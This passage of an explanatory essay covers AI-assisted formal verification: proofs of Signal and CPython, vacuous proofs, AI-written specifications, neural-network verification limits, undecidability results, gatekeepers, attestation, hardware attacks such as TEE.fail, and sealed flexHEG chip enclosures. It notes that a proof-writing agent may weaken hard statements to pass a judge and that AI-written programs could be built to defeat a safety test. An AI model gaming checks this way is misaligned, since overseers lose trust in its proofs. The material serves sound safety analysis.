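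Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles considers this a real but small gain, because people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles says Claude wrote a billion lines for the project in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

### Software that people use

Two projects have since moved closer to the software on ordinary computers and phones. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 are behind one of them, which deals with x86 and glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that this is harder because glibc on x86 tends to run about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V before a simple C program reaches its own first instruction. Even the function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the glibc version that the team had to analyze, compared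 with 14 in the musl version.

The team started in mid-September 2026 and published a proof about a complete run of a small program on October 30. The theorem assumes, among other things, the exact processor model of the team's test machine, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before reaching the programmer's own code, and guarantees a specified ending only for runs that get past start-up. Six weeks is very fast for such work, but the proof covers one small program, which is far less than 123 libraries.

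The other project proved something much richer than the absence of crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified the core code of the messaging app Signal as compiled for the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones. They divided the work as follows:

1. An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean, with guidance from people.
2. A team of AI agents searched for proofs without human help.
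3. Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification, and the system accepted only those that passed.

The properties include forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become private again after such a theft. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not alter Signal's code to make it easier to verify.

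The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. An error in those lines could make a valid proof misleading. There is only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines is still three times the length of the entire seL4 kernel in 2009. Other projects can reuse the processor model, but each new program needs its own specification.

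### Proofs that establish nothing

The worst case is a proof that passes every check and establishes nothing of interest. Engineers who verify hardware have known about this problem for decades. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces the term "vacuity" to 2001 work by Beer and colleagues, who noticed that a property can hold because its condition never arises. For example, a rule might require an infusion pump to stop within a second whenever a nurse presses the emergency button. The rule holds in any model where nobody can press the button. Commercial hardware verification tools now routinely check for vacuity, but systems built from AI agents generally have no equivalent check.

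An AI system that must produce both a program and its proof has more ways to go wrong, since it can simplify the program until the theorem becomes trivial. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes a script that automatically rejects several kinds of empty proof about data-storage software. In one, the condition for accepting a write is always false, so the theorem holds because a store that never accepts data never returns out-of-date data. In another, the update operation discards the new data and resets the store to its initial state. In a third, the theorem covers an empty set of cases. The script recognizes only the patterns its writers thought of.

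*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a more general check. A program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict one another. This check would catch the false theorem that assumed 3ˣ = 5 for a natural number x.

A mistake prompted this check. An AI system had formalized an entry from a reference work on mathematical functions, about the points where certain integrals equal zero. The usual safeguard is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. Here the two appeared to match, and only a review of the proof revealed that the assumptions could not all be true at once.

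Contradictory assumptions are easier to catch than a specification that omits a requirement, because a machine can look for them. The placeholder check would pass a pump controller that always outputs 0, because the proof that 0 lies between 0 and 5 depends on what the conclusion says. Someone has to know that the pump is supposed to deliver a drug to see what is wrong with that controller.

Keles points out that readers could once assume a team that had spent years on a proof had not proved something trivial, because its reputation was at stake and other researchers would examine and build on the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, but the number of expert reviewers has not grown to match.

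### Who checks a specification that AI wrote?

Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide what "correct" means. It might mean that the queue never corrupts memory, or that items leave in the order they arrived. They also have to decide whether the proof may assume that the computer never runs out of memory. An AI can make these choices in seconds, but the people who rely on the proof may have wanted different ones.

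Human review, the obvious remedy for wrong specifications, is far from reliable. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write verified programs in Lean. The agents found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. These findings are open to dispute, since people can disagree about what a short description of a program meant. Still, the programs were small, and the experts who built the benchmark had accepted all 80 entries.

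The audit also suggests that AI can help with reviewing as well as writing, but AI reviewers miss errors too. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, and some accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

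In the study of graduate-level Lean statements, 29% compiled but were unfaithful (89.5% minus 60.5%). If a judge missed a quarter of those and never rejected a faithful statement, about 7% of all statements would be wrong but accepted, or roughly one in nine of those accepted. This is only an illustration, because the two studies concern different tasks. The calculation also treats the errors as accidents. An agent rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken a difficult statement, as Tolmach and Klaus warn, and it may learn which weakened statements the judge accepts.

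An existing program can sometimes replace a written specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads code in Rocq and produces the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. AI models then translated and verified 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook without human help. The method suits any job where the new version should do what the old one did, but it doesn't help when the old version is wrong or doesn't exist.

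Existing programs can also be used to check formal descriptions written by AI. Tolmach and Klaus report that when leading AI models wrote such descriptions of real distributed systems unaided, the syntax was almost always right but only about 46% of the behavior matched the code. In one case, the real program replaced old votes with new ones, while the description kept both.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) reports much better results from testing before proving. CPython is the program that runs almost all Python code, and because Python has no precise written definition, CPython's behavior serves as the definition. Claude agents translated its functions into Lean line by line, then compared each Lean version with CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A function counted as finished only after a second agent, which had not written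 it, agreed that the work was sound.

By November 9, 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The agents had also produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 concern faults that let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory. Tests on tens of thousands of inputs do not prove that a copy is exact, so theorems about the copy may not hold for Python itself. But AI agents did most of this modeling work, which Dickson expected AI to be slow to help with.

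### Harmless to every other system

If all of this succeeds, a company could prove that its program never crashes, leaks data or lets an attacker take control. That proof would not answer the objection, raised in the debate over Dickson's essay, that innocent requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server.

Taken literally, the claim that a program can harm no other system is false for every program that communicates, because for any message it can send, there could be a badly written receiver that breaks on it. A provable version would have to list the receivers, down to the version number, and describe what each can safely handle, and the list would be out of date within days.

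The work on the 123 libraries suggests a way around part of this problem. If engineers prove that no request can crash the database server or corrupt its memory, they don't need to verify the senders, including any AI among them, to prevent those failures. ARIA's move toward cybersecurity relies on similar reasoning. Each system that gets a proof adds to the protection, and no one has to predict what an AI will send.

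Formal verification does not rule out harm that involves no malfunction. A server that deletes a hospital's records on instructions from an authorized account is working as specified. So is a bank's computer that makes a payment after a fraudster has persuaded the customer to approve it. To rule these out, someone would have to specify which deletions and payments the owners would regret, which is not a question about software.

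Security specialists seem to have the narrower kind of property in mind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among its priorities. The entry describes mechanisms that provably prevent an AI from taking specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without permission. It was not among the six priorities that participants rated most cost-effective. The paper discloses that one co-author helped found a company that could benefit from the recommendation.

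### Dickson's fourth limitation after two years

Dickson's timetable was wrong about writing proofs. In the autumn of 2026, AI agents produced proofs about more than a hundred libraries and about the working code of Signal, before anyone had built the superintelligent systems that the proofs are supposed to guard against. In 2024, it was reasonable to expect that verifying a large program would keep taking a team of specialists several years. Dickson had allowed that AI would probably help with proofs, so the error is smaller than it looks. The new proofs still weaken the argument that verification is rare because it is impractical, at least for software. Much of the obstacle was the price of labor, as Omohundro maintained.

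The claim about models and specifications has held up better, because the successes in software relied on things that the physical threats lack. Nobody had to debate what "does not crash" means, and the same definition worked for every library. The agents that modeled CPython could run the original code tens of thousands of times for each function, at almost no cost, and correct the model wherever its behavior differed. Nobody can expose a human body to a new virus tens of thousands of times to find a model's errors, and people have yet to agree on what a model of misinformation should predict.

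AI might still overcome this, for example by designing experiments that reveal more from fewer trials, or by finding simple bounds like those that made the water tank safe. A good sign would be an AI-written model of a physical system whose stated error limits remain correct when independent engineers try to find violations. A longer proof about a program would not show whether AI can do this.

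## Can the AI model itself be verified?

The proofs described so far cover the software, machines and filters around an AI, but an AI model is also a program. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which compute outputs from inputs by fixed arithmetic, so engineers can state a property of a network and try to prove it. The network's size soon makes this difficult. Some researchers also argue that theorems about computation rule out a safety proof for any sufficiently general AI, however fast verification tools become.

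### Bounds on a small network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. In most of the networks that researchers verify, the neuron then replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and training sets their values.

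Suppose a network with two such neurons sets an infusion pump's rate from a sensor reading x, which lies between 0 and 4:

```
a = ReLU(x − 1)
b = ReLU(3 − x)
rate = a + b
```

The rate must not exceed 5. To prove this, bound propagation computes the range of each quantity, layer by layer. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 3, a lies between 0 and 3. So does b, which puts the rate between 0 and 6, and the proof fails. This is a false alarm, because a reaches 3 only when x is 4, and b only when x is 0.

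One remedy is to split the range of x in two. If x is between 0 and 2, a is at most 1 and b at most 3. If x is between 2 and 4, a is at most 3 and b at most 1. The rate is at most 4 in both cases, which proves the property.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. Over the whole range of x, a is never more than 0.75x, and b is never more than 3 − 0.75x. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives a maximum rate of 3, which is the true maximum. The best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting.

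Bounds loosen as networks get deeper, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Suppose u and v each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes half their sum and half their difference, and the next layer does the same to the results. Together, the two layers halve u and v, so the true ranges are −0.5 to 0.5. The range calculation still gives −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the true range. After 20 such layers, the calculated range is 1,024 times as wide as the true one.

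Straight-line bounds would be exact for that example only because it leaves out ReLU. With ReLU, they lose precision at every neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative, and looser bounds leave more of these neurons in the next layer.

### Why exact answers are hard

A tool can remove the imprecision by splitting each uncertain neuron into two cases, one where its sum is positive and one where it is not. With 300 uncertain neurons, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good bounds eliminate most of them early, but sometimes too many remain to check.

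In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a computer can quickly check a proposed violation, but a fast method for finding violations in every network would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The corresponding network has one input for each variable and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 if the inputs satisfy every condition, and the second is positive if any input is not 0 or 1. Determining whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at zero or below therefore solves the puzzle.

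No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

### The scale that tools have reached

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares the leading tools on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks such as these:

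| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Two sentence classifiers | 4,000 each | All points in a region around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label |

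*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, as it had been a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet16. Kimi K2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had about a trillion in 2025. Leading companies rarely disclose the sizes of their current models.

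Even these comparisons overstate what the tools can do. Language models are transformers, and the two transformers in the table have only two or three layers. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, to make verification easier. The competition gives a fair idea of what general-purpose tools can attempt, but some research is more ambitious. Ladner and colleagues cite 2026 work toward verifying large GPT models.

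The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, but researchers had chosen those problems to fit strict time limits. The second-place tool, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had Claude write it over two months, so AI has made verification tools easier to build, though vibecheck uses the same basic methods as its rivals.

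The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how much its input can change, as well as on its parameter count. If only one pixel of an image can change, most neurons may stay clearly on or clearly off, and the remaining cases are manageable. Far more neurons could be either on or off when every pixel can change.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. One benchmark includes a network trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value. It labels 84% of test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks label well over 90% of them correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label is stable for 66% of the images. For a network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, accuracy falls to 57% and the proven share falls to 35%. Across six networks trained to resist such changes, 2,994 of 60,000 verification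 attempts were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

### Stability is not honesty

The property most often verified is robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the output. Robustness is useful for a camera that must recognize a stop sign despite a few specks of dirt. But a robust model can still be wrong. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust, and so is a chatbot that gives the same false answer however the user phrases the question.

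It is hard to define a small change to text. Adding "not" to a question about whether to take a drug changes only one word, but it should also change the answer. The sentence classifiers in the competition avoid this problem by using a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The tool then proves that a small network gives the same label everywhere in a box around the numbers for a sentence's paraphrases. One of these networks recognizes when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a robot.

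That is closer to a safety property, but the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. The box contains the paraphrases its designers generated, but a user may think of one outside it. The box may also contain points that correspond to unrelated sentences. Even a perfect proof that the classifier recognizes the question would not show that the chatbot answers it truthfully.

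Proving that a model is honest would require formal definitions of what it believes, in terms of its internal numbers, and of what its words assert. Proving that it is harmless would require a formal description of what people do with its answers. Larger computers would let verification tools analyze larger networks, but they would not provide a specification of honesty or harmlessness.

### Rounding and faulty tools

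The pump controller's "not a number" fault came from a proof that treated computer arithmetic as ordinary arithmetic. Many network verifiers make a similar simplification. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In a common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If the computer subtracts first, it gets 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different chips may add them in different orders. A tool that calculates with exact numbers can therefore "prove" a property that the running network violates.

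This caused trouble for the competition's scoring. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove the exact property while another found a violation of the slightly relaxed one, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, the organizers required inputs to meet the limits exactly and ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that this run also involves rounding, so the result for a borderline case may change on another machine. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on ordinary processors rather than graphics chips.

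The tools also have bugs. The organizers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers include networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs. It would be more reliable if each tool produced a proof certificate that a small, separate program could check. The organizers describe requiring these certificates as a longer-term goal.

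### Proofs from a model's mechanism

Bound propagation treats a network as a series of arithmetic operations. Understanding how the network solves its task might make a much shorter proof possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest number from a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

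There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and a computer can try them all. A shorter proof can use the transformer's mechanism, which is to give more weight to larger numbers and copy the one with the most weight. Such a proof shows that this happens and bounds the effect of everything else in the network. The team wrote 102 proof strategies and found that a more accurate understanding of the mechanism led to tighter bounds.

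The main difficulty was that trained weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern. These mostly cancel out in practice, but without an explanation of why, a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the result in the worst direction, and these worst cases compound from one step to the next.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the approach to networks that had learned another task, combining rearrangements of five objects. Proofs based on the mechanism ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and established at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

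In both projects, the researchers knew the right answer for every input and could check every input by brute force. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces, and for most of them nobody has defined a correct answer. The results show that understanding a network can shorten proofs about it, but nobody understands a frontier model nearly as well as these researchers understood theirs.

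### Rice's theorem

Better tools or better explanations might overcome the problem of size, but other arguments against verification concern limits that apply to any tool. They start from Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs it on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction, making the prediction wrong.

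In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this to nearly every question about behavior. Take any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can always finish and correctly determine whether a program has the property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof, which runs roughly as follows:

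1. Suppose a procedure D could decide the property for every program.
2. A program that runs forever without answering either has the property or lacks it. Say it lacks it, and pick a program Q that has it. (Otherwise, swap the two.)
3. For any program M and input w, write a new program N that runs M on w, discards the result and then behaves like Q.
4. If M stops, N behaves like Q and has the property. If M never stops, N never answers and lacks it.
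5. D's verdict on N would therefore reveal whether M stops. No procedure can do that for every M, so D cannot exist.

The theorem does not apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always takes a fixed number of steps. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that one could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs to a network that takes L bits. The theorem does apply when engineers run the network in a loop, as they do to build an agent, with no limit on its running time or memory.

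### What the 2026 theorems add

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. It has one rulebook for programs to permit and another for programs to forbid, and it can apply a rule only if a machine can check the evidence in finite time. Whether such a rulebook can be complete depends on the requirement:

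| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Watching a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but it can never prove that the program won't take one. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote.

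Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook would accept as proof that the program is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, so the program is safe but the rulebook cannot certify it. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker, with fewer than 950 extra characters in four trials.

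The gatekeeper can always answer a question about what a program does within a time limit by running the program until the limit, but it can't always find the answer much faster. A program can run the gatekeeper's test on itself and then do the opposite of what the test predicts, so a test that is right about every program must sometimes take nearly as long as running the program.

These constructions are rare among ordinary programs. In 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught every unsafe program whose status the simulation could establish. The theorem therefore does not predict how often verification fails in normal engineering, though this result gives little assurance if an AI writes programs specifically to defeat the test.

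Gumbau Mezquita considers systems that rewrite themselves. The main theorem applies Rice's result to a new property, that a program's safety status stays the same after its next modification. If a modification rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no procedure can correctly predict for every program whether its status will stay the same. One of these conditions is that a program that never answers counts as unsafe.

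The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about one program. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes further than the theorem in concluding that only a system that has stopped changing its behavior can have a lasting certificate. Suppose a pump controller constantly rewrites the part that chooses a rate, but a fixed outer layer limits that part's running time, supplies 0 if it gives no answer, and caps every rate at 5. Engineers can prove that the controller's output stays between 0 and 5, even if its behavior keeps changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted modifications can avoid the theorem, though this prevents some self-improvement.

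*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no general gate on self-modification can both accept every change that is an improvement and reject every change that is not. Exhaustive checking restores the guarantee when the list of proposed changes is finite and the test is bounded. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) shows that, for most practical limits on total risk, a statistical classifier has to approve an ever smaller share of good changes, while a gate that verifies each change can keep approving them at a steady rate.

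A third line of argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) treats each interaction with an AI as a record of the input, the output and the policy. The theorem states that for any sound formal system there is a threshold n such that the system cannot prove that a particular record both complies with the policy and has complexity above n.

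The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such a statement, a small program could search through all its proofs, find the first one and print the record it is about. The program's length would grow only with the number of digits in n, so the program would be a short description of a record that the system had proved has no short description.

Hasan's inference that no verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity does not follow, because the unprovable part is a record's complexity, not its compliance. Suppose the policy is that a pump's rate must not exceed 5, and a record contains a million random digits of sensor data followed by a rate of 3. Checking that 3 is less than 5 proves that the record complies, even if nobody can prove that it is complex.

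### Admitting only what comes with a proof

These theorems show that a sound checker must leave some safe programs uncertified, not that an unsafe program can get past it. Omohundro's answer to Turing, that engineers need to verify only the programs they choose to write, therefore also applies to Rice's theorem and the 2026 results based on it. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that hardness results don't make every restricted system hard to verify, although it doubts that any general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended use.

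Melo and colleagues propose building AI from parts and operations already proved safe, so that each combination is also proved safe. They also describe a simpler design for any model that is guaranteed to finish running. A separate function checks each output, and if the output fails, the system substitutes a default that passes. Every final output therefore passes the check, whatever the model does. They acknowledge that writing the checking function is the hard part.

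Pérez-Acle similarly concludes that a gatekeeper can work without classifying every program, as long as it has a checkable set that includes all the programs it must admit and no forbidden ones. Linux already works this way for eBPF, which lets users run small programs inside the operating system's kernel. A verifier admits only programs it can prove safe.

The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs, and how many depends on the property and the method. Pérez-Acle tested every valid program of up to four instructions in a simple language. Sound methods certified 98.2% for the rule against a forbidden action, but only 42.6% of those with a known status for the rule about secrets. Very simple checks reject a larger share of safe systems as the systems grow. In a separate test on small abstract machines, a check that allowed only machines with no forbidden action anywhere accepted 71.9% of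 the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

A program's rejection may not matter if the programmer can write another that does the same job and comes with a proof. For a pump controller, the programmer can usually do this by adding a cap. But there may be no provable substitute for a trained network that translates speech or writes software, and such networks make current AI useful. The theorems allow engineers to build provable systems, but they do not guarantee that those systems can do what a frontier model does.

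### What Gödel's completeness theorem covers

Tegmark and Omohundro argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail. The theorem does imply that a statement without a proof is false in at least one mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, but that structure need not be the system the engineers had in mind.

Pérez-Acle's self-searching program shows the difference between being unsafe and lacking a safety proof. The program searches for a proof of its own safety from a sound set of axioms for arithmetic, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. It never finds one, so it never performs the action, yet its safety can't be proved from those axioms. By the completeness theorem, the axioms must therefore also hold in some structure where the program does act. That structure contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary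 number, and the program acts after one of these numbers of steps. No attacker can make a real computer do that, so the missing proof reflects a limit of the axioms rather than a weakness in the program.

Stronger axioms can prove this program safe, but they can't prove the safety of a new program that searches for proofs from those stronger axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no sound set of axioms that a computer can list will settle every such case.

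The inference does hold for a finite machine with an exact description, but checking every state is rarely practical. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Many properties have much shorter proofs, but the completeness theorem doesn't guarantee that a given property has one.

### Working around the network

Both sides agree that nobody can currently verify a frontier model's weights. Hatfield-Dodds thinks these models are far too large to verify, and Ammann offers no guarantees about what happens inside them. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to avoid the problem by having AI extract a network's knowledge as ordinary code, but no one has done this for anything close to a frontier model.

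Defenders of formal verification therefore rely on gatekeepers, which check what an AI produces instead of the AI itself. Even if an AI has a trillion parameters, the controller it designs for a power grid may be a short program with a clear specification. Gatekeepers are much less useful when the AI produces a stream of advice or decisions that no one can specify in advance, because the gatekeeper then has to check the model's own judgment.

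## Does the proof describe the machine in use?

A gatekeeper is also a program, and it protects people only if it is running on the machine that acts. Dickson's fifth limitation is that the proof can't show this, so he expects people to need continuous inspections. A machine that looks right may have defects or back doors, and a chatbot's users can't see the machine at all. Dickson adds that AI companies would probably refuse inspections, and that inspections would create new security risks.

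Rival states can check a certificate with minimal trust in each other, as Dalrymple and colleagues argue, because both can run the same proof checker on the same file. But the file describes a design, so the states also need evidence that a particular machine follows it.

### Signed software and secure boot

Secure boot makes a machine check its software before running it. In an infusion pump, it could work like this:

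1. The manufacturer proves that the controller program meets its specification, then signs the compiled file with a secret key.
2. The factory puts the matching public key and a small start-up program in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite.
3. When a nurse switches on the pump, the start-up program checks the signature on the next program. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the controller.
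4. If any signature is invalid, the pump does not start.

The pump then won't start if an attacker replaces its controller with a program that can output 6. Phones and most new computers already use secure boot, and it adds little to their cost.

The hospital still has to trust the manufacturer to guard the key and to sign only the file that the proof covers. The pump may also accept an older signed version with a known fault, unless its designers block downgrades. Secure boot gives no remote evidence of what software the pump is running, and a counterfeit pump without secure boot could look the same from the outside.

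### Remote attestation

Attestation is cryptographic evidence of what hardware a remote machine has or what software it is running. A user sends the machine a random number. The processor calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded, then signs the hash and the number with a secret key inside the chip. The user checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the hash with the verified file's hash. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.

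The operator could still answer this request honestly and then send the user's messages to another machine. To prevent this, the attested software can create an encryption key and include its public half in the signed statement, so that only that software can read the messages.

Cloud companies already sell this service using secure enclaves, areas of a processor designed to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. With enclaves, one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The customer still has to trust the company that secures the chip. Song objects in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and works only on certain chips. Support for large AI models also came late. In April 2025, Nvidia's version did not yet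 cover jobs that use several GPUs (the processors that run most AI), according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

Attestation identifies software but not the machinery connected to it. Someone could leave a synthesizer's attested controller running and connect the valves to a different computer. Every attestation would still be genuine, but the attested controller would no longer operate the valves.

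### How hardware can defeat a correct proof

Even when the right software runs on the right machine, a proof assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled, and attackers can make that assumption false. The seL4 developers state that their proof makes this assumption.

Memory chips store bits as electric charges, and heavy use of some cells can flip bits in nearby cells. In binary, the pump's limit of 5 is 0101. If the first bit flips, the limit becomes 1101, or 13. The proof about the original program is still correct, and an attestation made at start-up still shows the original hash. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that bit flips on an Nvidia GPU reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. Error-correcting memory could stop the early attacks on GPUs, but *GPUThor* (2026) presents an attack aimed at GPUs with this memory.

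Programs can also leak secrets through timing. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. Engineers can prove that it outputs only yes or no, but that proof doesn't cover running time. A slower "no" means that more of the guess was right, so an attacker needs at most about 208 guesses (8 × 26) instead of 209 billion (26⁸). *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey, lists attacks that recovered secret keys, some from enclaves, by observing how programs use shared parts of a processor.

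A leak of this kind is especially serious for attestation, because anyone with a chip's signing key can sign a false statement about what the chip is running. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracts keys from the enclaves of recent Intel and AMD server processors. An attacker with access to the machine places a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000. According to SecurityWeek, attackers can also use the extracted attestation keys to compromise Nvidia's protection for GPUs.

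*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, to the same weakness. Current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory location the same way, so patterns in the traffic reveal secrets. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Chip makers could therefore fix the problem, but only in new hardware.

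AMD announces no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because the product isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). That may be reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company, since strangers can't easily get into its data centers. It is much less reassuring when the operator is the party under suspicion, as in a treaty between rival states, because the operator can open any of the machines.

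Physical security does not stop every attack on these keys either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

### Sealed enclosures and flexHEG

A tamper-evident seal shows an inspector that someone has opened a machine. A tamper-responding enclosure detects the intrusion and erases the machine's secret keys without waiting for an inspection, as bank card terminals already do.

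Petrie and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple, propose such enclosures for AI chips in a report that ARIA commissioned. Their design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would seal each chip in a box with all of its memory and a "guarantee processor" that monitors the data going in and out. If someone tried to open the box, it would erase the keys and could permanently disable the chip. An attacker would have to get past these defenses before attaching a device like the one in TEE.fail.

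The guarantee processors could also combine their evidence. If 10,000 chips train a model and each securely counts its own operations, the devices could add up the counts and sign a statement that the total is below an agreed limit, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. This partly answers Dickson's worry that inspection would expose a company's secrets. Owners could set the guarantee processor to block computations that break a set of rules, which comes close to the proof-checking hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

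Everyone who relies on the system has to trust the factories. Petrie and colleagues want an open-source design that anyone can audit, but an audit of the design can't show that a factory followed it, so they also want the supply chain monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. One way to do that would be to dismantle a random sample. If inspectors found nothing wrong in 300 boxes from a large batch, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the batch had been altered. That is good enough for a limit on total computation, but not if a single leaked key would let someone forge statements for the other boxes.

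FlexHEG is far less mature than attestation. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect that early ones may have to compromise on security and the complexity of their rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still described the devices as conceptual, so any estimate of their cost would be largely guesswork. An AI chip is also harder to seal than a card terminal, because it gives off hundreds of watts of heat and the attacker may be a government.

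### Proving which model wrote a reply

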